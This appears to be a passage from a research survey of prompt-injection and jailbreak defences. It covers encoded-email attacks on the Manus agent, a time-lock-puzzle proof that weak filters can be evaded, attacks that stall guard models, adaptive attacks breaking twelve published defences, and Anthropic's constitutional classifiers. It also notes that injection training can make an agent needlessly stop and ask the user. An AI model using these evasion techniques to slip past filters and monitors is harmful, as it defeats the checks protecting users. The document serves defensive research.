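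A test of the agent Manus is closer to a controlled comparison. According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, researchers at Salt Labs first sent an email with a hidden instruction in plain text to a Gmail account connected to Manus. Manus started to follow the instruction, but a security mechanism interrupted it and the user got a warning. The researchers then tried several encodings, and one of them, an obscure way of writing program code, worked. Manus decoded the content, apparently to display it, and in doing so ran the code on a server before the warning appeared. The test code was harmless, and the developer has since fixed the flaw.

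An agent's guard has to identify an attack before the agent acts. The guard in Manus eventually identified the attack, so a test that scored only its verdicts might have counted this as a success.

### A mathematical limit on weaker filters

Better training might remove many of these blind spots. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, training cannot remove all of them if the filter has much less computing power than the model.

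The main theorem assumes a filter that runs significantly faster than the model. Developers may train the filter by sending prompts to the model and observing the answers, but the filter can't use the model's internal workings. It must also let innocent prompts through, and these must be varied enough that it can't just memorise them. Finally, the theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which take little time to make but a fixed, much longer time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

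The standard time-lock puzzle starts with a random number *r* and a number *n*, the product of two secret primes *p* and *q*. Starting with *r*, the solver has to square *t* times in a row, keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n* each time. The answer is *r* to the power 2^*t*, modulo *n*. Each squaring uses the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. Whoever made the puzzle knows *p* and *q* and can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent 2^*t* modulo (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

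In a small example, *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. The solver squares ten times and gets 16. The maker reduces 2^10 = 1,024 modulo 60, which leaves 4, and calculates 2^4 = 16 directly. In a real puzzle, *n* is far too large for the solver to factor, and *t* can be large enough to keep any chosen computer busy for as long as the maker likes.

The proof uses such a puzzle to hide a harmful request inside a prompt that looks innocent:

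1. A language model that writes innocent prompts picks each token partly at random. Ball and colleagues designed a way of picking tokens that lets anyone with the same language model work backwards from a finished prompt to the random bits behind it.
2. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, with the solution of a time-lock puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits, and the attacker uses them in place of real ones to write a prompt. The result reads like any other innocent prompt.
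3. The target model recovers the bits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.
4. The filter could recover the bits too, but it doesn't have time to solve the puzzle. Without the solution, it can't distinguish these bits from random ones, so it can't distinguish the attacker's prompt from an innocent one.

A filter that could tell the two kinds of prompt apart could also be used to break the puzzle quickly, which the assumption rules out.

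Ball and colleagues proved that such a target model exists by constructing one on paper. They acknowledge that its behaviour is contrived, since no ordinary chatbot searches its prompts for hidden puzzles. The theorem therefore gives no estimate of how many attacks a filter would miss in front of a real model. They still conclude that external filters cannot make AI safe, which goes further than the theorem. They defend this conclusion by pointing to cryptography, where weaknesses that first looked artificial have led to real losses, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016.

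The theorem doesn't cover classifiers that read the model's internal state. It also doesn't apply to rules that limit the agent's actions, because such rules don't have to tell the two prompts apart. Two further theorems extend the result to filters with much more computing power, but they require a model that cooperates with the attacker, for instance by sharing a secret key.

*Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) applied the idea to unmodified chat products, using prompts that take more computation or context to decode than a guard has available. All 12 harmful requests got through on Gemini, DeepSeek Chat and Grok, and 11 of 12 got through on Mistral's Le Chat.

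### Cleaning the text first

Many of the disguises that Hackett and colleagues tested are easy to remove. Before the detector runs, ordinary software can convert look-alike letters to standard ones and delete characters that don't display. These steps follow fixed rules and take almost no time. The model must receive the cleaned text too, or it may process something in the original that the detector never received.

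Cleaning can damage legitimate text. Persian and several Indian languages use invisible characters to control how letters join, and some emoji depend on them. Cleaning also does nothing about synonyms or malicious words scattered through a novel, and it cannot make strongly encrypted text readable without decrypting it.

Ball and colleagues also considered filters that rewrite prompts, and connected them to watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in generated text to show where it came from. If a watermark can survive a certain kind of rewriting, an attacker can use the same technique to get a hidden request past a filter that rewrites prompts that way. This result again concerns a specially constructed model, and it depends on watermarks more robust than any that researchers can yet prove secure.

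### A larger filter, and how attackers can stall it

A filter that reads the whole text at once would remove the weakness behind Prompt Overflow. Developers could also keep the small filter and limit the model's input to what the filter can read at once, but then the model could no longer work on long documents.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise that uses fewer resources: adding up weak signals from neighbouring pieces of text. In their example, three adjacent pieces scored about 0.32 each, below the blocking threshold of 0.5. The rule subtracts 0.11 from each score, roughly the highest that harmless text normally gets, and the remainders add up to 0.63, which is enough to block the prompt. That was a single case, and the rule would not catch other attacks in the same study that got through with a highest score of only 0.02 or 0.03.

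The more ambitious option is to use a full language model as the guard. Ball and colleagues object that a guard as powerful as the model would itself have to be made safe, and that if it is trustworthy, people might as well use it for the task instead. The second objection is weaker for agents, because a guard needs no access to the mailbox or the bank account, so an attacker who fools it gains less than one who fools the agent. But running the guard before every action roughly doubles the computation, and a text that misleads one model may well mislead another.

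The guard also takes time to answer, and attackers can make it take longer. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) describes an attack that places text on web pages and in files. The text imitates the checklist a guard works through and asks for many more checks of the same kind. The guard treats the added checks as part of its task. Across eight models, it produced 13 to 63 times as much text as usual before reaching a verdict. Earlier methods, which mostly try to distract a model with unrelated puzzles, increased the output to at most 1.2 times the usual amount. Protect AI's detector, placed in front of the guard, gave the attack texts less than a 0.1% probability of being an injection.

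Setting a time limit on each check means deciding what happens when it runs out. The system can fail open, which lets the agent act without a check, or fail closed, which stops the agent. Zhou, Wang and colleagues tried both on a test shop with ten shopping tasks and a limit of 30 seconds per check.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Checks that timed out |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 0 |
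| Attack, fail open | 6 of 10 | 17 |
| Attack, fail closed | 3 of 10 | 34 |

With only ten tasks, the differences in completed tasks could easily be chance, and the unchecked actions matter more. When the system failed open, the agent entered payment details and placed an order during an eleven-step task in which ten of the checks timed out. When it failed closed, the guard blocked 34 of 55 actions. The damage can also spread to other users. In a separate test where several agents shared one guard, one poisoned document delayed harmless agents for around two minutes and cut their throughput by 23%.

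The study's figures don't consistently support its conclusion that stronger reasoning models make the problem worse. The same hostile web page slowed a guard based on GPT-4o-mini by a factor of 28 and one based on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, by a factor of 7. Keeping the guard's answers short appears to help more than choosing either kind of model. ShieldAgent, a guard trained to give a brief analysis and stop, resisted the hostile text. It ran on for long only when the experimenters forced it past its normal stopping point, which an attacker who controls only a web page can't ordinarily do. A small classifier that outputs only a score is even harder to stall this way, but it has the blind spots that made people want a larger guard.

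### Checking what comes out

The last common reply is to let disguised text through and inspect the model's output. If a model decodes a request for weapon instructions and answers in plain language, a moderation model can check the answer no matter how the attacker disguised the question.

An attacker can also ask the model to disguise its answer. Adversa AI used a version of its method as a jailbreak on Google's Gemini. Gemini wrote the forbidden text and then encrypted it inside its sandbox, so an output filter could not recognise it in the visible reply. The success rate had fallen sharply by August 2026, and Adversa AI can't say whether Google changed the filters or the model.

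Ball and colleagues also prove that harmful and harmless outputs can be indistinguishable even to a filter that runs for longer than the model. The theorem matters only where harm is hard to judge, as with a business plan that saves money by quietly steering a company away from certain kinds of client. They agree that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognise.

An agent's outputs include tool calls and the results of its own programs. In the Grok attack, the decrypted instructions were briefly in plain text between the sandbox and the model, where an injection detector could have read them. The vendor Adversa AI says its own product, which tracks what an agent reads and runs, stopped the same chain of steps in a coding agent as soon as the decoded text appeared. A detector would still have to recognise the decoded instruction as an attack, which is difficult if the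 attacker has written it in ordinary, polite language.

The company recommends that other developers' software ask the user before an agent contacts a new network address, and show the full address, including any data inside it. If no one is available to ask, the software should refuse. This approach relies less on recognising text. In Grok's case, the user would have seen their own name and conversation in a link to an unfamiliar site, without the software having to decrypt anything.

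## Twelve published defences against attackers who adapt

Hackett and colleagues tested disguises that change the spelling or wording of existing attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises until they work. For most of the defences, the designers had measured attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the paper appeared at the 2026 USENIX Security conference.

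### Four kinds of defence

Three of the twelve defences change the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to show the model which text to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. RPO, a defence against jailbreaks, adds a passage that software has optimised against known attacks.

Another three train the model on examples of attacks. StruQ and MetaSecAlign do this for prompt injection, and Circuit Breakers does it for jailbreaks.

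Four of the twelve defences are detectors: Protect AI's, Meta's Prompt Guard, PIGuard, and Google's Model Armor. Model Armor is proprietary. The other three are versions of BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model, trained further on both harmless prompts and known attacks.

The last two defences depend on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the untrusted text. If the model doesn't repeat the word, the text has probably overridden its instructions. MELON runs the agent twice, and the second time it replaces the user's request with a request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the untrusted content.

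None of the twelve defences is a security control. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs, which set the agent's plan before it reads untrusted text, because most of the attacks would certainly have failed against them.

### How the attacks improve

Every attack in the study repeats four steps: propose candidate texts, score how the defended system responds to each, select the most promising, and update the method for proposing more. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop with three kinds of software and with human attackers.

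The team mainly used a search program against agents. It keeps a pool of earlier attempts and gives some of them to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes new versions. Another language model rates each attempt from 1 to 10, because a yes or no from the target wouldn't show which failures came close. The program stops after 800 attempts if none has succeeded. The team used reinforcement learning against most of the defences that don't involve agents. This method adjusts the attacking model itself so that it writes more texts like the ones that scored well. They used a third method, based on the target model's internal calculations, only on RPO.

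The search program received each detector's verdict and confidence score, and the reinforcement-learning attacker got the methods section of the paper describing the defence. People in computer security normally assume that an attacker knows the design. Nasr and colleagues also assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all.

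The human version was an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text that was inserted into a tool's output in AgentDojo, the simulated workplace described earlier. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran, and then try again. Nobody told them whether a defence was in place. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the length of the text in tokens, which encouraged people to keep refining attacks that already worked.

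People and the search program both attempted 29 of the same scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the program succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the people, because they made many independent attempts at each scenario and the program ran only once on each. Among participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%.

The contest's success rates per submission are less informative. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9% of submissions succeeded without Prompt Guard and 24% with it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers that much, and the difference may reflect who attempted each challenge and how long they kept trying. For GPT-5, the rate rounded to zero both with and without Protect AI's detector.

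### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

The table shows the results on AgentDojo. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with the benchmark. The adaptive attack is the search program, which ran on 80 cases. The number of attempts is the median needed for a first success, excluding cases where the program never succeeded.

| Defence | Agent's model | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Attempts needed | Tasks completed |
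|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Spotlighting | MetaSecAlign | 1% | 99% | 37 | 68% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| MetaSecAlign's training | MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| Protect AI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
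| Prompt Guard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

With Spotlighting, the attack success rate rose from 1% to 99%, the most striking contrast, but the 1% was measured with Spotlighting added to MetaSecAlign, a model that already resisted the fixed attack. On Gemini, Spotlighting made almost no difference even to the fixed attack. For MetaSecAlign alone, the fixed-attack rate is 2% in the paper's text and 5% in its table, a small discrepancy compared with the 96% rate under adaptive attack.

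The team tested the other four defences differently. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO, 100% against Circuit Breakers, and every case the team tried against StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker could switch the model from one task to another, such as from judging a text's mood to spotting spam, and the model did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy.

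Attacks on MELON succeeded more often when the search program was given details of its design. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, the success rate was 76% without those details, because some texts happened to trigger the harmful call only in the run with the real request. When the program was given the paper and the code, it found texts designed to make the agent behave differently in the two runs, and the rate rose to 95%.

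Earlier in 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues bypassed eight defences against indirect prompt injection, with a success rate above 50% against each (*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*).

### Why the detectors missed the attacks

Two of the four detectors barely reduced the fixed attack's success rate, which was 30% with no defence, 28% with Model Armor and 26% with Prompt Guard. PIGuard stopped the fixed attack completely and did best against the adaptive attack, but the agent it protected completed only 39% of its tasks, down from 74%. Protect AI's detector reduced task completion by the same amount, and the adaptive attack still succeeded 90% of the time.

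Many of the successful injections read like ordinary office instructions. One that got past Protect AI's detector presented deleting a file as a record-keeping rule for rescheduled meetings. Others described an email to the attacker as a routine notification. Real mailboxes contain many similar sentences, so a detector strict enough to block these injections would also block legitimate work.

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace such failures to defences that judge the text instead of checking whether the agent's next action serves the user's task. They retested seven defences, including Prompt Guard and PIGuard, on a small model, Qwen3-4B. The best attack on each set-up succeeded, on average, 21.7% of the time when attacks were fixed and 41.8% when they were adaptive. Part of that increase comes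 from the choice of cases. The researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases, but the adaptive attacks needed far more resources, so they ran those on only 40 cases, chosen because they were vulnerable.

Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having against careless or opportunistic attackers. Their figures support a modest version of this, since detectors added only a little work for the attacker. When it succeeded, the search program needed a median of 13 attempts against undefended Gemini and between 21 and 46 against the same model behind a detector.

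### Stacked detectors

Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still got through when they combined several detectors, even though one detector might catch an attack that another misses. This shows that combined detectors can fail. But they give no success rates for the combinations and tested most of the defences one at a time, so their results don't show how much a second detector adds.

The benefit depends on whether the detectors miss the same attacks. Suppose two detectors each miss 20% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, both miss an attack only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. In general, if the miss rates are *p* and *q* and the correlation between the misses is *ρ*, the share that gets past both is

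*pq* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

If the detectors' misses have a correlation of 0.6, both miss about 14% of attacks (0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16). The second detector still helps, but much less than the 4% from simple multiplication suggests.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tried to measure how much the failures of seven jailbreak safeguards overlap. The safeguards included a guard model and a filter for improbable text, and most of the tests used Vicuna-7B, a weak model from 2023. Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, so two safeguards can fail on the same requests even if they work differently. To allow for this, the researchers ran the same attack twice with no safeguard. The two runs succeeded on much the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards overlapped measurably more than that. The experiment therefore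 doesn't support the usual assumption that different safeguards fail independently, but it also doesn't show that their designs share a weakness.

Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted from the results for each layer alone that the full stack would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%. The best layer, the guard model, let through 3% of attempts by one attack method and 19% by another, even though the second method had only a thirtieth of the search budget.

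An adaptive attacker can also test texts against the whole stack at once and keep only those that pass every layer. This is easier when all the layers look for the same signs of hostility, because an attack worded as a polite office instruction shows none of them.

### What real attackers can do

The main reason to doubt that 90% describes the risk in practice is that someone who emails an injection to a stranger's agent won't normally see a detector's score, and may never find out whether the agent opened the email. The models in the study are also older now. Even at the time, GPT-5 Mini resisted attacks better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the search program succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in 75% of cases with no defence and 49% with PIGuard.

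An attacker who gets no feedback can practise on a copy of the detector. Three of the four detectors are free to download, and a few dozen attempts were often enough. Attackers may not need much expertise either. According to *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a 2025 workshop paper, AI coding assistants can read a defence's code, work out its assumptions and write attacks that exploit them. These attacks raised success rates by up to 50–60% on three defences, including Data Sentinel and MELON.

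Practising on a copy of the target helps an attacker most when the copy uses the same model. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, replayed the texts from 62 successful attacks. The texts worked again in 67% of trials on the same model, but in 12% on a different one.

Those replays come from a benchmark, presented at ICML 2026, that measures how much repeated attempts help an attacker. One language model attacks another in 21 scenarios, such as persuading an assistant to approve a rejected paper or to reveal a previous user's password. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and remembers everything it has tried. The defender starts each round with no memory of the earlier ones, as an agent does when a new email arrives. Three models each played both roles, for a total of 945 contests.

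| Defending model | Success in the first round | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

A test that stopped after one attempt would have made all three models look nearly immune. The success rate was still rising at the fifteenth round. More attempts alone would raise it somewhat, but learning from earlier attempts seems to matter more. In a separate test on three scenarios, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers who also had 15 attempts but no memory of them won none.

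The defenders in this benchmark had no tools, so a successful attack means only that the model wrote something forbidden. Most combinations of attacker, defender and scenario had five contests, which is too few to rank the models.

The benchmark results suggest that a prompting defence can help with some attacks. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the defender to trust the main text over later additions that contradict it. Successful attacks that used a forged authority to get a paper accepted fell from 13 in 45 contests to none. Attempts to extract the previous user's secret succeeded 18 times in 45, with or without the paragraph.

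*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a longer test, in which an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets over hundreds of rounds. It covered nine defence set-ups and more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. The only one that held used ordinary application code to check each response before delivery, and it leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. The secrets were planted for the test, so the developers knew what the check had to find. Developers have no equivalent list of the harmful instructions an email might contain.

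### More training attacks and more varied ones

The alternative to filtering an agent's input is to train its model to resist injected instructions. Developers often do this by having software attack the model, saving every injection that works, and retraining the model on the collection. One would expect a larger collection to give better protection.

The Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH researchers who had retested the seven defences checked this in November 2026 in *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They ran two published attack programs against Qwen3-4B on the same 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and produced 4,282. They then retrained one copy of the model on each collection of attacks and tested both copies against three attacks that neither had seen, two of them adaptive. The most successful of the three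 hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 47.5% of cases and the other copy in 27.5%.

The test had 40 cases, chosen because they were known weak spots, so those rates represent 19 and 11 hijacked tasks. Repeating the comparison with another training method and another model gave much smaller differences. The larger collection did worse in two set-ups, by one task and by two, and better by one task in the third. These results are good evidence that more attacks don't automatically bring more protection, but weak evidence that they reduce it.

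He and his colleagues suspect that the attack programs find one trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, and then repeat it in thousands of wordings. Both programs reward variety, but they measure it by how much the wording differs, so RL-Hammer could score well by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

PIPETTE, the system they built in response, rewards new tricks instead. A language model describes how each successful attack redirected the agent, and software reduces these descriptions to a list of recurring strategies. Another model then judges how well the list already explains each new attack, on a scale from 0 to 1. The extra reward for an attack is

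success × (1 − how well the list explains it),

where success is 1 or 0. A working attack that the list explains at 0.9 earns 0.1, while one that it explains at only 0.2 earns 0.8. A failed attack earns nothing, however original it is.

Standard training on this more varied collection gave the lowest worst-case success rates in all four set-ups, between 2.5% and 20%. The collection was also the largest for both models, so its size may also have contributed. The researchers used a model to judge coverage and haven't checked its judgements against human ones.

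### Ignoring the instruction but keeping the email

PIPETTE's second stage is meant to keep the agent from abandoning the user's task whenever something looks suspicious. It trains the model to check whether the latest tool output contains instructions, and then whether each planned action serves the user's request. Training also rewards each word that the model would be more likely to write if told to ignore the injection than if told to obey it.

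The next table shows what happened to Qwen3-4B under one fixed attack, which imitates the markers that separate the parts of a conversation.

| Defence | Attack success | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.19% | 31.90% |
| Prompt Guard | 0.24% | 16.19% |
| PIGuard | 1.43% | 30.95% |
| PIPETTE | 1.43% | 58.10% |

Prompt Guard had the lowest attack success rate. But an agent using it completed only about half as many tasks as an agent with no defence, because the filter discarded the whole of any tool output it flagged, including information the user needed. Anyone able to email the agent could use this to stop it working. Prompt Guard was also less effective against a fixed attack that mentions the agent's tools. That attack succeeded 31% of the time with the filter and 42% without it.

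When it wasn't under attack, the agent completed about 64% of its tasks with either filter and 62% without one. That conflicts with the large drop that Nasr and colleagues measured for PIGuard on Gemini, and with the many harmless outputs PIGuard flagged in Liu's test. The studies don't explain the disagreement. A detector's effect on normal work evidently depends on the model and the set-up, so developers would have to measure it on their own agents.

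Training can also make an agent too cautious. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to change a password on its own. The original model used its tools to fetch the verification code and changed the password. After training against injections, the model stopped and asked the user for the code. Dhouib and colleagues think such training teaches a model to distrust any guidance in a tool's output, because the examples constantly punish following bad instructions and rarely reward following good ones.

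Their remedy is to include training tasks that the model can complete only by following legitimate guidance. They insert injections into some of these tasks and train the model to predict the same next words that the original model predicts when the injection is absent. On AgentDojo, this cut the attack success rate against a Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0%, while the model's success rate on ordinary tasks fell by one percentage point. But the attacks were all fixed in advance, so the test doesn't show how the model would do against an attacker who adapts.

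A model trained to ignore injections has an advantage over the usual kind of filter, which can only pass an email or reject it. The model can reject the injected instruction and still read the due date on the invoice, and it can consider the user's request when it decides. The low attack rates for Claude Opus 5 also come from the model itself. But an attacker can still try to change a trained model's judgement, and attacks on MetaSecAlign had a 96% success rate.

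PIPETTE did hold up against some adaptive attacks. With around 250 attempts per task, they succeeded in at most 10% of cases on three models. On one of those models, GPT-OSS-20B, the stronger attack had succeeded 92.5% of the time before the training. However, the attacker was a small, 4-billion-parameter model, and He and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with a larger budget might do better. The same attacker succeeded in at most 12.5% of cases against a small version of MetaSecAlign, while the attacker Nasr and colleagues used succeeded in 96% against a version of a different size. The results aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that PIPETTE hasn't yet faced an attacker as strong as theirs.

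## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a filter that held up better

Some filters have done much better against determined attackers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are designed to stop users from jailbreaking a model to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. People spent more than 3,000 hours trying to jailbreak an early version, and nobody found a method that worked on all the test questions.

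Anthropic now depends on such filters to sell its strongest model, which comes in two forms. Only organisations Anthropic has vetted can access Mythos 5.2 directly. Anyone can use Fable 5.2 because it has stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### From a list of rules to two classifiers

The developers start with a "constitution", a plain-English list of what the classifiers should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked topics include buying and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed topics include high-school chemistry and lists of common medications. Sharma and colleagues found that listing allowed topics was essential for keeping false positives down.

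A language model without safety training then writes questions and answers in every category. Software translates and rewords these examples or disguises them with known jailbreak techniques, and another model invents new attacks. The developers add harmless text so that the classifiers also learn what ordinary use looks like. They can cover a new danger by editing the list and generating new examples, without waiting for real attacks.

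The input classifier checks the user's prompt. It is also trained to block attempts to set up a code for the model's answers, because a coded answer could get past the output classifier.

After each token the model writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The software cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a threshold. In the training data, the developers give every partial answer the same label as the complete answer. The software can't take back words the user has already read, so it ends the answer after a single high score. Later in training, the developers therefore put more weight on the highest score so far.

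### Two systems in the 2025 study

The study's best-known results come from two different systems. Human attackers tested an expensive prototype, but the low costs were reported for a later version that was tested only against automated attacks.

Anthropic invited 405 people to test the prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and about 183 actively participated. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that works on nearly every question in a subject. The test had ten questions about weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 4,720 hours in total, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports described a jailbreak that got the prototype to answer all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai,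 which made it useless as a product.

The later version used smaller classifiers and a much longer list of permitted subjects. Automated jailbreaks about chemical weapons succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and, according to Anthropic, 4.4% of the time with them. Refusals of ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in the sample of 5,000, and refusals of chemistry questions rose more noticeably. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. Software had composed the test attacks in advance, so an attacker who adapted to the classifiers might succeed more often.

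### Reading the question and answer together

Further testing showed that an attacker could get past the two classifiers by splitting the harmful meaning between the prompt and the answer, so that neither looked harmful alone. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer alongside the prompt. It was harder to evade but cost 50% more to run.

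They recovered the cost with a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal state. For each token, a language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that carry information about the text so far. The probe turns them into a probability of harm:

*p* = σ(*W*·*ψ* + *b*)

Here *ψ* is the list of activations, *W* and *b* are numbers learned in training, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token on an open model with 27 billion parameters, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

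One odd token could trigger a false alarm, so the training averages scores over 16 tokens before converting them into a probability. A conversation labeled harmful because it ends with weapon instructions may begin innocently, so the training gives most weight to the places where the probe assigns the highest probability of harm. The probe can then rate the innocent opening as harmless without a penalty, but it incurs a large penalty for assigning a high probability of harm in a harmless conversation.

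In the finished system, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The probe can be oversensitive because a flag only triggers a second check. Its scores also correlated less with the larger classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' scores did with each other, so the combination catches more than either alone. Ball and colleagues' theorem about weaker filters doesn't apply to the probe because it reads the model's internal state.

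The table compares the designs. A high-risk break is an attack that drew answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight weapons questions.

| Design | High-risk breaks | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost, relative to the first design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
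| Two stages, no probe | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Two stages with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The saving in cost is clear. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running the model. The gain in robustness is less certain. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 breaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The three newer designs together had 8 breaks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the original rate. That is better evidence, although the questions and bounty terms also changed. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, no attack got all eight questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

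Anthropic also advertises an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from the 2025 study. In the newer comparison, the old design's refusal rate was only 0.073%, so the drop in that comparison was about a third.

### Later tests and a wider ban

A bug-bounty participant found a universal jailbreak, and outside experts found some in the two-stage version without the probe. The UK's AI Security Institute produced another with an automated attack, which it announced in February 2026 in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*. Anthropic has since added countermeasures to that attack.

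In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that over 1,000 hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak. The US government nevertheless ordered Anthropic to suspend access that month over what the company called a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (quoted in Willison). *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

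With the wider list of forbidden subjects, the classifiers flagged much more legitimate work. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. At launch this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" triggered this switch. On a graduate science test, Fable 5's score fell from 93% to 56% with the classifiers active, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. Anthropic has since reduced the problem. Early figures in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) show about 55% fewer blocks for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1, and Anthropic describes the safeguards as equally robust.

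### Why weapons are easier to filter than injections

Anthropic's classifiers probably did better than the detectors in the agent tests partly because they are larger. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers resisted jailbreaks better when they were larger or had more training data. Their classifiers are versions of Claude, whereas the free detectors that Hackett and colleagues tested had fewer than 200 million parameters. But injections would still be harder for a large classifier to detect than weapons questions, which have several features that help a filter.

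**The filter covers a narrow subject.** Few people have an everyday reason to ask how to purify a nerve agent, so a filter can block the whole subject without affecting many legitimate users. This advantage shrinks quickly when the filter must also cover cybersecurity and most of biology, as happened with Fable 5. A filter can't block prompt injection by subject, because attackers ask for the same ordinary actions as users do.

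**Harm in the text itself.** Working instructions for a weapon are dangerous no matter who asked for them, so a filter can usually judge them from the text alone. Some cases still depend on who is asking, which is why Anthropic gives vetted researchers access to answers that Fable withholds. But an injection may read just like a legitimate request, as in the earlier example of the request to send invoices to a bookkeeper.

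**The attacker needs a long and accurate answer.** Someone without training who wants to build a weapon needs correct answers to many questions and can't tell which are wrong. Each sentence gives the output classifier another chance to stop the model, and disguising the answer tends to make it less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a graduate science test under two such disguises, and its score fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other.

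Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to show how needing many answers affects an attacker's chances. They assume the attacker is as good as their best participant and has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps of a process is 0.6 to the power of 10, or about 0.6%.

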